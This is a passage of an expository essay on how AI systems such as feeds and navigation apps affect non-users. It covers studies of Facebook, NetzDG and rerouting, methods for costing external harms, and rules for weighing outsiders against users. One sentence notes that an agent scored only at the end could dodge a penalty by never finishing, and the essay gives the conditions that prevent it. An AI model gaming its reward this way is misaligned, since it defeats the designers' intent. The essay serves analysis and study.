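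Cowen noticed that the 50% figure came from comparing some towns with others. When the newspaper asked about the whole country, the researchers attributed one-tenth of anti-refugee violence to Facebook. The national figure is the one that matters for judging how much a platform harms outsiders, and Cowen would have started the paper with it.

Cowen and Thompson also objected to the measure of ordinary Facebook use. The researchers had estimated it from people who interacted with Nutella's German page, assuming that Nutella fans live everywhere and have no particular politics. They found 21,915 of these people, or about five per municipality. The criticism is fair for any claim about Facebook use in general, but it weakens the 2019 draft less, because the draft's main results use the AfD page and the Nutella page serves as a check that gives similar answers.

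Cowen also objected to the outage result. He quoted a passage from the 2018 draft saying that internet outages had no consistent effect by themselves, whereas the 2019 draft reports the 70% fall. An estimate based on a handful of attacks can easily change like this between drafts. He added that even a real effect might only show that attackers use Facebook to organise, as they might once have used the telephone, and not that Facebook makes anyone more hateful. That may well be right, but it concerns how Facebook leads to attacks, and a refugee whose home is burned down suffers the same harm either way.

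The paper, which passed peer review in 2021, claims that Facebook helps turn existing hatred into violence, not that it creates hatred from nothing. The outages support this as a short-run effect, since they show what happens when people lose access for a few days. They can't show what Germany would be like if Facebook had never existed, because people would then have found other ways to meet and organise.

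### Germany's moderation law

In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly after users reported them. The law let Müller and Schwarz study the link between online hate and attacks again, this time using a change that lasted for years. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared places with many and few AfD Facebook followers before and after the law. If online hate contributes to attacks, removing some of it should reduce attacks most in the places where the most people were reading it.

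The researchers first checked whether the law changed what people posted. On Twitter, posts about refugees by the most hostile users became about 19% less toxic, according to software that estimates how many readers would find a post rude or disrespectful. For followers of the AfD, the fall was about 5%. They could collect only posts that were still online, so part of the fall comes from deleted posts.

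Attacks also fell more in places with more AfD followers. The study used 10,080 incidents from 2016 to 2019 and reports a 1% reduction for each additional standard deviation of followers per head. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in places with more and fewer followers, as this design requires.

The 1% may understate the effect. It comes from the researchers' main analysis, which uses the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of attacks. When numbers are large, this function behaves like a logarithm, so changes in it can be read roughly as percentages. But most places had no attacks in most quarters, and near zero the function is close to the number itself. The estimated fall was 0.009, which is between 7% and 8% of the average before the law, 0.12.

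Neither percentage measures the law's total effect on refugees' safety, because a comparison between places can't detect a benefit they all shared. To estimate the total effect, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared Germany with a weighted average of 21 other countries that had followed the same path before 2017. This comparison suggests about 250 fewer hate crimes a year against all groups, not only refugees. The estimate is less certain because anything else that happened in Germany but not in those countries could have contributed to the difference.

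The federal election of September 2017, for example, came days before the law took effect. If the end of the campaign had calmed people down, attacks should have fallen where the AfD had many voters. They instead rose there relative to other places, so the election is unlikely to explain why attacks fell where the party had many Facebook followers.

The study also provides some evidence about how the law worked. Attacks by groups fell twice as much as attacks by individuals, although the researchers knew the number of attackers for only 9% of incidents. A large household survey found no sign that social media users had become friendlier to refugees. Both results fit Cowen's suggestion that people use Facebook to organise. They also show how a convenient proxy measure can mislead, because a company that asked its users about their attitudes to refugees would have concluded that moderation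 did not help refugees.

Moderation can also harm other third parties. *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights* argues that tight deadlines, unclear rules and reliance on AI lead platforms to remove lawful but controversial posts. People who would have read those posts also lose out, and they are unlikely to know it. Use of the moderated platforms in Germany rose by about 8% relative to other platforms and countries, so the law doesn't seem to have driven users away. But usage doesn't measure what people were prevented from saying. A later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025), suggests using language models to soften hateful posts, which might distort debate less than deleting them.

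### Separating the platform from its ranking algorithm

Platforms may have obeyed the law partly by showing hateful posts to fewer people, but the researchers say they can't separate the effect of this from the effects of deleting posts or of users becoming more careful. The other studies can't isolate the ranking algorithm's effect either. A Facebook outage cuts people off from their groups, messages and event pages as well as the feed, and students whose whole campus leaves TikTok lose their friends' videos as well as the ones the algorithm picked.

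The distinction matters because shutting down a platform and changing its feed are different decisions. Let $H_0$ be the harm to outsiders if the platform didn't exist, $H_r$ the harm with its present ranking, and $H_c$ the harm if it showed the newest posts first. Then

$$\text{platform effect}=H_r-H_0,\qquad \text{ranking effect}=H_r-H_c.$$

Suppose a region would have 100 attacks a year without the platform, 110 with a newest-first feed and 112 with the current feed. The platform causes 12 attacks a year, but switching to newest-first would prevent only 2 of them, so a regulator who blamed the ranking algorithm for all 12 would expect too much from changing it. A ranking designed to calm people down might reduce attacks to 95, which would prevent more attacks than closing the platform.

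Ranking experiments have mostly studied people who read the feed. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, attacks on the other political side stayed about as common, but they didn't ask the people attacked how it affected them. The 2026 study of X by Epstein and colleagues compared posts with users' own values. Both studies help show what an algorithm promotes, but neither shows whether anyone who doesn't read the feed is worse off.

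*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, a field experiment, comes a little closer to measuring effects on non-users. According to Jiménez Durán and colleagues, users who were shown less toxic content became less likely to post it. That should benefit the people such posts are about, though the experiment didn't follow them. Showing users less toxic content also reduced some measures of engagement, so a company that optimised for engagement would have a reason not to do it.

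Most experiments assign feeds to individual users at random, which is part of why effects on non-users are hard to measure. Suppose a platform gives a calmer feed to 1% of its users. Almost all of a refugee family's neighbours still have the old feed, so the family's risk hardly changes, and comparing users with each other wouldn't detect the change anyway. To measure effects on non-users, the platform would have to change the feed for whole towns and compare what happens to people there with what happens to people in towns that keep the old feed.

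Even that might not be enough for rare harms. Suppose Facebook changed its ranking in a random half of German municipalities for a year. At the average rate for 2016 to 2019, each half would normally have about 1,260 attacks on refugees, and chance alone would typically make the halves differ by about 50. A new feed that prevented 5% of attacks in its half would prevent 63, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. The feed would need to prevent about 11% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because attacks tend to come in waves, the true threshold is higher.

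More common harms would be easier to study. Researchers could count threatening messages sent to refugees' organisations in the two halves of the country, or ask refugees in both halves whether strangers had insulted them in the past month. To measure exclusion, they could show students different feeds on different campuses and ask students without accounts how often they had missed an event because they hadn't heard about it. Neither study would require the outsiders to know anything about ranking algorithms.

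## Adding up costs that fall on outsiders

Judging whether an AI should have acted differently requires more than an accurate measure of the harm to each outsider. A navigation company, for example, also has to compare the residents' total loss with the drivers' total gain, in the same unit.

### The calculation

For each affected group $g$, the yearly or lifetime cost is the product of five numbers:

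$$C_g=N_g\times p_g\times\Delta_g\times T_g\times v.$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in the group, and $p_g$ is the chance that the AI's action affects a given member. $\Delta_g$ is how much worse off an affected person is than under the baseline, $T_g$ is how many years the effect lasts, and $v$ is the value of one unit of loss. When loss is measured in life satisfaction, $\Delta_g$ is in points and $v$ is the UK Treasury's £13,000 per WELLBY. A group that gains has a negative $\Delta_g$, so summing over all groups gives the net cost.

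Suppose 300 people live on a quiet street, and one in fifteen of them works nights or sleeps lightly. Extra traffic lowers these people's life satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year and doesn't affect anyone else. The cost is

$$300\times\tfrac{1}{15}\times 0.3\times 1\times £13{,}000=£78{,}000.$$

An analyst who knew only the average loss on the street, 0.02 points, could set $p_g$ to 1 and get the same answer. Studies usually report averages, so this method is often easier. But if the analyst also multiplied the average loss by 1/15, the estimate would be fifteen times too small.

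The baseline affects both how many cars to count and which people to include. If 1,000 cars a day use the street and 200 would have come without the app, the app added 800. Those 800 would otherwise have passed other people's homes, so the calculation should include the benefit to the people who live there.

### Pricing one more car

The marginal external cost of an activity is the cost that one more unit of it imposes on other people. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour use a main road, and each takes ten minutes to drive it. One more car slows each of the others by 0.6 seconds, a total delay of ten minutes. The extra driver notices only her own ten minutes, but her trip uses twenty minutes of people's time, including hers.

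Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) set out the standard remedy, a tax on an activity equal to what it costs other people. If time is worth £8 an hour, an extra driver who delays others by a total of ten minutes would pay £1.33. Drivers who value the trip enough would pay, and others would travel later or take the bus. Nobody would have to ask them why they were travelling. The tax doesn't compensate the people harmed unless somebody passes the money on to them.

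Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues apply the same idea to software in *POTs* (2018). They compare the social benefit of the settings a company chooses with that of the best available settings, and liken the gap to Pigou's gap between private and social costs. Even a company that wants to maximise social benefit can leave such a gap if its estimate omits non-users. For one class of benefit functions, they show that the gap grows roughly with the square of the error in the company's estimate when the error is small. Halving the error would then remove about three-quarters of the gap, so even a rough figure for the residents could be much better than leaving them out.

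The marginal cost of a car also depends on how many cars are already there. If speeds and types of vehicle stay the same, changing the traffic from $q_0$ to $q_1$ cars a day changes the average noise by

$$10\log_{10}\frac{q_1}{q_0}\ \text{decibels}.$$

Increasing traffic on a quiet street from 200 cars to 1,000 adds a noticeable 7 decibels. Taking those 800 cars off a main road that carries 20,000 reduces the noise there by less than 0.2 decibels, which is too little to notice. But each extra car causes much more delay on a full road than on an empty street. Moving cars from the main road to the quiet street can therefore save time while disturbing more people, and an app that counts only time will keep rerouting cars this way.

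### What navigation apps do to a city

In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues) mentions this case and a similar one in the Italian mountains in October 2024.

In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) analysed 90 news articles about traffic incidents caused by navigation technology. They found harms including congestion, damage, pollution and accidents. Communities and governments had responded by closing streets, lowering speed limits and banning turns.

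This is a good checklist of costs to include, but news articles, like complaints, can't show how common the harms are, and they tend to leave out streets that an app has made quieter. The countermeasures also have costs. Closing one street may send the cars down the next, and the calculation should then include the residents there.

Google has much better data on the benefits. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment, also published in the journal *Nature Cities*, in ten large US cities. In each city, Google chose about 100 often-congested stretches of road and changed Google Maps to prefer other routes with similar travel times and types of road. For six months, each city alternated daily between the changed and ordinary versions. The change altered the recommended route for fewer than 2% of the trips Google observed.

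| Roads | Typical change on days with the new routing |
|---|---|
| The congested stretches | Speeds about 2% higher, fuel consumption rates 0.5% to 1% lower |
| All roads that lost or gained traffic | Speeds about 0.35% higher |
| The same roads at the busiest times | Speeds about 0.5% higher |

Switching a whole city at once captures effects on drivers without the app, which a comparison between individual drivers would miss. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, make this point about controlled studies of recommenders in general. Google's design measures the benefit to everyone on the road, so its results are good evidence that routing can help some non-users.

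Those non-users are other drivers. Arora and Kreidieh report speeds, fuel use and emissions, but no figures for noise, crashes or sleep. In Atlanta, the new routing spread cars from the central highway across more roads, mostly around the edge of the area, and people may live beside those roads. Choosing alternatives of a similar type should have kept many cars off small streets, but this doesn't show how people near the new routes fared.

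The experiment's baseline is also ordinary Google Maps, so it can't show what a city would be like without navigation apps. Cornacchia and colleagues studied this by simulating traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS data from thousands of private vehicles, and varying the share of drivers who followed a navigation service from 0% to 100%.

In simulations of heavy traffic where every driver followed a navigation service, cars used 12% to 14% fewer stretches of road in Florence, 4% to 7% fewer in Milan and 10% to 14% fewer in Rome. Much of the traffic moved to highways and other major roads, which make up about 6% of each network. Those roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. This suggests that apps may spare many quiet streets at the expense of people who live beside big roads. But the simulated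 services relied on typical traffic conditions instead of live ones, so they couldn't respond to a sudden jam by diverting highway traffic through a town like Leonia.

The effect of one more user also depended on how many drivers already used the service. In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70% to 80% of drivers followed a service, about 27% below the level with no service. In Rome, some services reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but raised emissions by as much as 9% above the starting level once most drivers had joined. A company that measured its effect on a city while it had few users could therefore be badly wrong about its effect after it had grown.

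### Costing one street

The numbers in this example are invented. An app sends 800 cars a day down the quiet street on 250 days a year, which saves each driver 1.5 minutes per trip. That comes to 5,000 hours a year, worth £40,000 at £8 an hour. The 300 residents lose an average of 0.02 points of life satisfaction, while 500 people who live on the main road gain an average of 0.005 points because it has less traffic. All money values are in the same year's prices.

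| Group | Effect over a year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 5,000 hours saved | +£40,000 |
| Residents of the quiet street | 6 WELLBYs lost | −£78,000 |
| Residents of the main road | 2.5 WELLBYs gained | +£32,500 |
| Total | | −£5,500 |

The app does slightly more harm than good. An analyst who left out the main road would report a loss of £38,000, almost seven times as large. But the estimated gain on the main road may be too high, since removing 800 cars from a road with 20,000 makes no audible difference. Any improvement would have to come from something else, such as cleaner air or an easier road to cross.

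The table also assumes that drivers who stay on the main road go no faster. If the road were badly congested, they would go faster, and their gain could outweigh all the other rows, so a real estimate would have to include it.

On average, each of the 200,000 trips saves its driver 20p, costs the residents of the quiet street 39p and benefits the residents of the main road by about 16p. The net cost to outsiders is about 23p per trip, which is worth 1.7 minutes of a driver's time.

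The app could apply Pigou's remedy without charging anyone. When comparing routes, it would add 1.7 minutes to the street's travel time, so it would send drivers down the street only if that saved them more than 1.7 minutes. Google's experiment similarly raised the "perceived cost" of congested stretches. The 1.7 minutes is an average, and the first cars on a quiet street add more noise than later ones, so the company should recalculate the penalty if traffic changes a lot.

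### Counting each effect once

An analyst adding up costs can easily count the same harm twice. If noise lowers the value of flats on the street, the lower prices already reflect the bad nights buyers expect, so adding the fall in prices to the loss of life satisfaction would count those nights again. Noise, lost sleep and lower life satisfaction are also three stages of one harm, so an analyst can measure all three but should put a price on only one.

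If a landlord charges a tenant £500 a year less because of the noise, the tenant gains what the landlord loses, so the rent cut doesn't change the total cost. A list of who gains and who loses should still include both the tenant and the landlord.

Some residents will also use the app. A resident's lost sleep and saved time are separate effects, so both normally count. But if the estimate comes from a survey of her life satisfaction, her answer already reflects any difference the saved time makes to her, so adding the saved time separately would count it twice.

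Dividing the blame between companies is harder. Suppose two apps each send 400 cars a day down a street that had 200. Together they add 7 decibels, and either one alone would have added 4.8. If one stopped while the other continued, the noise would fall by only 2.2 decibels. If each company reports that reduction as its share, the two reports add up to 4.4 decibels and leave out more than a third of the extra noise. Each figure correctly measures how much one company could reduce the noise by itself. A regulator who wants the total should compare the street with both apps to the street with neither.

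### Small losses, many people

One trip down the street costs each resident about an eighth of a penny. An engineer who rounded this to zero for every trip would miss the whole £78,000.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a version of this mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. The victims end up in agony, though no torturer has made any of them noticeably worse off. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts.

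Some harms may be zero until traffic reaches a certain level. Perhaps nine cars out of ten disturb nobody, and the tenth wakes the night nurse. If the app can't predict which car will be the tenth, it should treat each one as having a one-in-ten chance of waking her. This gives the same total as assigning a tenth of the harm to every car.

The company can't consistently ignore small losses if it counts small gains. Nobody's life is much better for arriving 1.5 minutes early, and the drivers' £40,000 comes entirely from adding up such savings.

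When a team multiplies a tiny effect by a large number of people, the total is only as reliable as the study that measured the effect, because any error is multiplied too. If the team overestimates the loss per person by 0.001 points and applies the estimate to 10 million people, its total will be £130 million too high.

### Why a survey of the street can't settle it

Break-even analysis starts from the decision instead of the harm. It asks how large an uncertain number would have to be to change the answer. Ignoring the main road, rerouting is worthwhile only if the average resident loses less than

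$$\frac{£40{,}000}{300\times£13{,}000}\approx 0.01\text{ points}.$$

The break-even loss is useful even if nobody knows the true loss, because it may be obvious which is larger. If the app had saved drivers £4 million a year, the break-even loss would be about 1 point per resident, and traffic noise would be very unlikely to harm a whole street that much.

Here it isn't obvious, and a survey wouldn't help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, with the usual 5% significance test, researchers need about

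$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. If $\sigma$ is 2 points and $\delta$ is 0.01, that is roughly 630,000 people on streets with the extra traffic and another 630,000 on similar streets without it.

A survey of all 300 residents and 300 people on a similar street could reliably detect an average loss only if it were at least about 0.46 points, roughly 45 times the break-even figure. A company that ran this survey and found "no significant effect" would learn almost nothing about whether to change the route.

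Researchers can make up for this by pooling results from thousands of streets and by measuring the stages between the traffic and the loss of welfare, such as noise. A microphone can detect 7 extra decibels within a few nights. Google's method of switching on alternate days would suit noise measurements well, because each street can be compared with itself. It would work less well for life satisfaction, since someone kept awake on Monday may still be tired on Tuesday.

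Crashes are too rare to study on one street, but analysts can combine records from many streets or count events that suggest a risk of crashes, such as speeding and sudden braking.

The analyst then links the stages, taking each link from the best available study. Suppose pooled studies find that every extra decibel at night gives another 1% of residents badly disturbed sleep, and that each of these people loses 0.3 points. These figures are invented too. The loss on the street is

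$$7\times 0.01\times 300\times 0.3=6.3\text{ WELLBYs},$$

or about £82,000 a year.

Uncertainty grows with each link. If the share of residents affected per decibel is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and each of them loses between 0.1 and 0.5 points, the total could be from £14,000 to £205,000. That range is too wide to settle the decision. Better research on how bad sleep affects life satisfaction would probably narrow it most, because the estimated loss per badly disturbed sleeper varies by a factor of five and the share affected by a factor of three.

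A chain of this kind covers only the harms the analyst thought of. Noise measurements would miss the loss to a parent who stops letting a child play outside because of the cars. Studies of motorways may also be a poor guide to streets where people are used to silence.

### Losses that last for years

Governments usually give less weight to costs and benefits the further in the future they are. A cost of $X$ in year $t$ has a present value today of

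$$\frac{X}{(1+r)^t},$$

where $r$ is the discount rate. University of York (2026) reports that the UK government has lowered its main rate from 3.5% to 3%, after a review led by two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains the three parts of the old rate. Half a percentage point was for society's preference for having benefits sooner, and one point was for the risk of catastrophes and similar shocks. The other two points were included because people were expected to become 2% richer each year, and an extra pound matters less to someone richer.

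Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, thought that 2% growth was too optimistic and recommended 1.5%. They also assumed that the value of an extra pound falls somewhat faster as people get richer, and subtracted half a point because rare economic disasters make it more valuable to have something put aside. This gave

$$0.5\%+1.25\times 1.5\%-0.5\%=1.875\%.$$

They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with market interest rates, a survey and international practice. They also added 1% because most public projects bring the smallest benefits when the economy is doing badly.

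The table applies different rates to the residents' loss, assuming that each year's loss comes at the end of the year.

| Discount rate | £78,000 a year for ten years | A single loss of £78,000 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | £780,000 | £78,000 |
| 1.5% | £719,000 | £49,900 |
| 3% | £665,000 | £32,100 |
| 3.5% | £649,000 | £27,800 |

Over ten years, changing the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% makes little difference. Whether the harm lasts matters far more. If residents got used to the noise and their loss shrank by a fifth each year, the ten-year total would be about £348,000 before discounting.

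If gains and losses stay the same every year, discounting both at one rate can't change whether the gains exceed the losses, but using two rates can. The Treasury's February guidance discounted effects on health and life at only 1.5%, on the grounds that a year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. The same argument seems to apply to life satisfaction.

If an hour of driving time is worth £9.50 instead of £8, drivers gain £47,500 a year from rerouting and the two groups of residents together lose £45,500, for a net gain of £2,000 a year. But over ten years, with the drivers' gains discounted at 3% and the residents' losses at 1.5%, rerouting produces a net loss of about £14,000.

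Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing the separate discount rate for health. Analysts would convert each year's health effects into pounds, letting the value of health rise over time, and then discount everything at the standard rate. If that value rises by 2% a year, the result is much the same as using a lower rate for health, but anyone reading the costing can see the assumption. An hour of a driver's time will probably also become more valuable as wages rise, so an analyst should let the values of health and time both grow. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so anyone discounting health effects should check the current guidance.

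The half-point for preferring benefits sooner matters more over much longer periods. By itself, it reduces the weight of a harm 100 years from now by about 40%, and the people who will suffer that harm had no say in the rate. Freeman and Groom kept the half-point but recommended also publishing undiscounted effects over time for projects that affect later generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

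### Reporting the result

Reporting only the £5,500 loss would make the estimate look far more certain than it is. In the next table, one number changes at a time while the others stay at their central values. The ranges are invented, except for the Treasury's range for a WELLBY.

| Uncertain number | Central value | Range | Net result | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per resident, quiet street | 0.02 points | 0.01 to 0.03 | +£33,500 to −£44,500 | 0.019 |
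| Gain per resident, main road | 0.005 points | 0 to 0.01 | −£38,000 to +£27,000 | 0.0058 |
| Value of a WELLBY | £13,000 | £10,000 to £16,000 | +£5,000 to −£16,000 | £11,400 |
| Value of an hour's driving | £8 | £5 to £12 | −£20,500 to +£14,500 | £9.10 |

Any one of the four estimates could reverse the answer. Setting them all to their worst values gives a loss of £119,000, and setting them all to their best gives a gain of £92,000. Both extremes are unlikely because they require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. A computer can produce a better overall range by picking a random value for each estimate, repeating this thousands of times, and reporting where most of the results fall. Estimates that share a source of error should vary together, as the two effects on residents would if they came from the same noise study.

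A total also doesn't show who bears the cost. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money. Decision makers also have to consider effects that can't be priced and how the costs and benefits are distributed. On this street, about 20 people bear all of the £78,000, at £3,900 each, while each driver gains 20p a trip. The team making the decision needs to know this distribution to answer the separate moral question of whether gains like these can justify such losses.

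A short summary for that team might read: "Sending cars down this street probably does about as much harm as good. We estimate that residents lose 0.02 points of life satisfaction on average, with a range of 0.01 to 0.03, and the harm outweighs the good if they lose more than 0.019. Nearly all of the harm falls on about 20 people who sleep badly because of the traffic. We have not put a value on children losing a safe place to play, or on residents having no way to object."

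## Weighing outsiders against the user when the estimate is uncertain

About 20 people on the quiet street lose £3,900 each, while drivers gain 20p a trip. The main rules for combining people's interests differ on whether gains like these can justify such losses.

### Three rules applied to one street

Suppose the app can send 1,000 regular drivers either down the nurse's street or along a slower bypass where nobody lives. Using the street for a year raises each driver's life satisfaction from 8 to 8.008, but lowers it from 5 to 4.7 for each of 20 light sleepers who live there. These numbers are invented, and we will treat them as certain for now.

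The simplest rule adds everyone's gains and losses with equal weight. The drivers gain 8 points in total and the sleepers lose 6, so the app should use the street.

The economist John Harsanyi defended this rule in the 1950s by imagining an impartial observer who must choose without knowing which of the affected people she will turn out to be. Here she has about a 98% chance of being a driver and a 2% chance of being a sleeper. Her expected change in life satisfaction is

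$$\frac{1{,}000\times 0.008-20\times 0.3}{1{,}020}\approx +0.002,$$

so she would choose the street. As long as the number of people is fixed, the best average is also the best sum. The rule gives nobody extra weight for being a customer.

The philosopher John Rawls objected that a sum treats different people's lives as if they were parts of one life. Unlike a driver who gives up some sleep for a faster commute, the nurse gets nothing in return. Rawls argued that people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" would make the worst position as good as possible, a principle known as maximin. Harsanyi replied with the case of someone who could leave a tedious job in New York for an excellent one in Chicago, but only by taking a flight with a tiny chance of crashing. Under maximin, she should keep the tedious job, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

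A milder rule still counts everyone but gives more weight to the worse-off. One version adds up the logarithms of people's welfare instead of the welfare itself. By that measure the drivers gain 1.00 and the sleepers lose 1.24, so the app should use the bypass. Each point counts 1.6 times as much for someone at 5 as for someone at 8. In this example, any ratio above 1.33 would change the route.

This rule requires more information than the sum does, because it depends on how well off the sleepers were to begin with as well as how much the traffic affects them. Language models' predictions of life satisfaction were least accurate for unhappy people, the people this rule is meant to protect.

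Governments apply a similar idea to money, using distributional weights. A common formula multiplies a person's gain or loss by

$$\left(\frac{\bar Y}{Y}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $Y$ is that person's income, $\bar Y$ is a typical income, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight falls as income rises. Take the cleaner on £15,000 and the lawyer on £120,000, whose equal losses were worth £2,300 and £18,400 by willingness to pay. If a typical income is £30,000 and $\eta$ is 1, the weights are 2 and 0.25, and both losses come to £4,600. So weights of this size don't favour the cleaner. They only cancel the effect of income on what people would pay. With an $\eta$ of 1.25, the figure that Freeman and Groom used for discounting, the cleaner's loss counts for about £5,500 and the lawyer's for £3,300.

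An analyst who uses WELLBYs shouldn't add income weights just to correct for willingness to pay, because that would make the same correction twice.

The last kind of rule sets a limit on harm that applies no matter how much the user benefits. Suppose the app must never take more than 0.2 points a year from anyone to save other people a few minutes. The sleepers would lose 0.3 each, so the app must use the bypass, even if there were a million drivers.

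| Rule | Drivers' gain | Sleepers' loss | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 8 | 6 | Street |
| Extra weight for the worse-off | 1.00 | 1.24 | Bypass |
| Limit of 0.2 points per person | Doesn't matter | 0.3 each | Bypass |

Limits are awkward because they treat nearly equal losses differently, allowing a loss of 0.19 but forbidding one of 0.21. They are also hard to apply to risk. Every car journey has some chance of killing a pedestrian, so a ban on taking any such chance would ban driving. A workable limit has to specify how likely the harm must be before the limit applies.

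Unreliable estimates strengthen the case for fixed limits on serious harm. An agent that compares a hundred plans and picks the one with the highest total will tend to pick a plan whose harms it has underestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The agent may also misjudge whether a plan breaks a limit, but a limit still stops a large imagined benefit from excusing a serious harm that the agent has noticed. For most decisions, then, it seems reasonable for an agent to add up the effects, giving some extra weight to people who are already badly off, and to keep fixed limits for serious harm.

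### Caring about people whose wishes are unknown

So far the effects were certain. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a way for an agent to take account of others when it doesn't know what they want. The agent learns by trial and error from a reward, $r_1$, for its own task. For an assistant, this is roughly what the user gets. When the agent finishes, leaving the world in state $s'$, its reward for the last step becomes

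$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s').$$

The numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are caring coefficients. If $\alpha_2$ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and if $\alpha_1$ is 0, it ignores its own task reward. The discount factor, $\gamma$, reduces the weight of later rewards.

$F(s')$ scores how good the final state is for others. To calculate it, the agent uses a set of value functions. A value function $V$ gives each state of the world a number for how well things would go from there. The set could contain one function for each of several people, or several guesses about the same person, and $P(V)$ is the probability of each. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest several versions of $F$, including these:

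$$F_{\text{average}}=\sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),\qquad F_{\text{worst}}=\min_{V:\,P(V)>0}V(s'),$$

$$F_{\text{no credit}}=\sum_V P(V)\,\min\bigl(V(s'),V(s_0)\bigr).$$

The average version weights possible benefits and harms by their probabilities. The worst-case version uses only the value function under which the final state is worst. The no-credit version penalises the agent if the final state is worse than the starting state, $s_0$, but doesn't reward it if the final state is better.

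Suppose a woman asks an agent to publicise a school reunion. Act A is to post an old class photograph with everyone's name, which is worth 10 to her. Act B is to post it without names, which is worth 6. One former classmate is at 5 now. There is a 90% chance that she would enjoy being found, in which case act A moves her to 8. There is a 10% chance that she is hiding from a violent former partner, in which case act A moves her to −40. Act B leaves her at 5 either way. With both coefficients and the discount factor set to 1, the average version scores act A at

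$$10+0.9\times 8+0.1\times(-40)=13.2,$$

and act B at $6+5=11$. The no-credit version replaces the 8 with a 5, because her gain doesn't count, and the worst-case version uses only the −40.

| Version | Act A | Act B | Choice | Chance of danger below which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.2 | 11 | A | 14.6% |
| No credit | 10.5 | 11 | B | 8.9% |
| Worst case | −30 | 11 | B | Only if it is zero |

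Under the average version, the AI posts her name because nine chances of a pleasant surprise outweigh one chance of disaster. Many people would find this hard to accept, since she never agreed to the gamble. The no-credit version fits the common view that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them.

The no-credit version can give up a large benefit to an outsider for a small one to the user. Suppose act C is worth 9 to the organiser and moves the classmate from 5 to 50, while act D is worth 10 to the organiser and leaves her at 5. The no-credit version prefers D, 15 to 14, because it counts the classmate's welfare as 5 under both acts. It also uses the starting state as its baseline, so it can penalise an agent for a decline that would have happened anyway.

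The worst-case version ignores probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of danger would rule out act A just as a one-in-ten chance would. In practice, the result depends on which unlikely possibilities the designer thought to include, and if the list is long enough, the agent might find no acceptable act.

The coefficients matter as much as the version. Raising $\alpha_2$ from 1 to 2.3 would make the average version choose act B, and lowering it to 0.8 would make the no-credit version choose act A. $\alpha_2$ also both converts the user's benefits and the outsider's welfare into a common unit and sets how much the outsider matters. A developer who doubled the scale of $r_1$ for technical reasons would therefore unintentionally halve the classmate's relative weight.

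If the score is delayed until the agent finishes, an agent that expects a penalty could avoid it by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if the agent loses some reward at every step, doesn't discount the future, and has some way of behaving that is guaranteed to finish. They also describe a version for people who are active at the same time as the agent. In that version, an agent that takes a hammer from a shared toolshed has a reason to return it as soon as it no longer needs it.

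They ran their experiments in small grid worlds and gave the agent the probabilities over value functions. With a real classmate, the main difficulty is estimating those probabilities.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers of general assistants mostly describe the behaviour they want in prose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, distinguish people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from people whose interests it should give weight to. The classmate belongs only to the second group, since she can't tell Claude what to do but her welfare still counts.

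The safety codes suggest fixed limits, and Anthropic sets seven hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These apply only when Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that an action is forbidden. They also restrict only Claude's own actions, so it must never assist an attack with a biological weapon but has no duty to prevent one by any available means.

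Ordinary harms are a matter of judgement. Anthropic lists eight considerations:

- how likely the harm is
- what difference Claude's action makes, for instance if the information is freely available anyway
- how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed
- how many people it affects
- whether Claude causes it directly or helps someone else who does
- whether the person affected consented
- how responsible Claude is, for instance if someone tricked it
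- how vulnerable the people involved are

For the class photograph, most of these considerations favour leaving out the names. Harm is unlikely but would be severe, the classmate hasn't consented, and Claude would be posting her name itself. If the school's website already lists everyone in the picture, the case for leaving the names out is much weaker. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, so adding the names on its own initiative would be worse than adding them on request.

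Anthropic suggests that Claude approach such decisions by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. Claude can't tell them apart, so its answer works like a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. If a task could do little harm, helping is fine even when most users have bad intentions.

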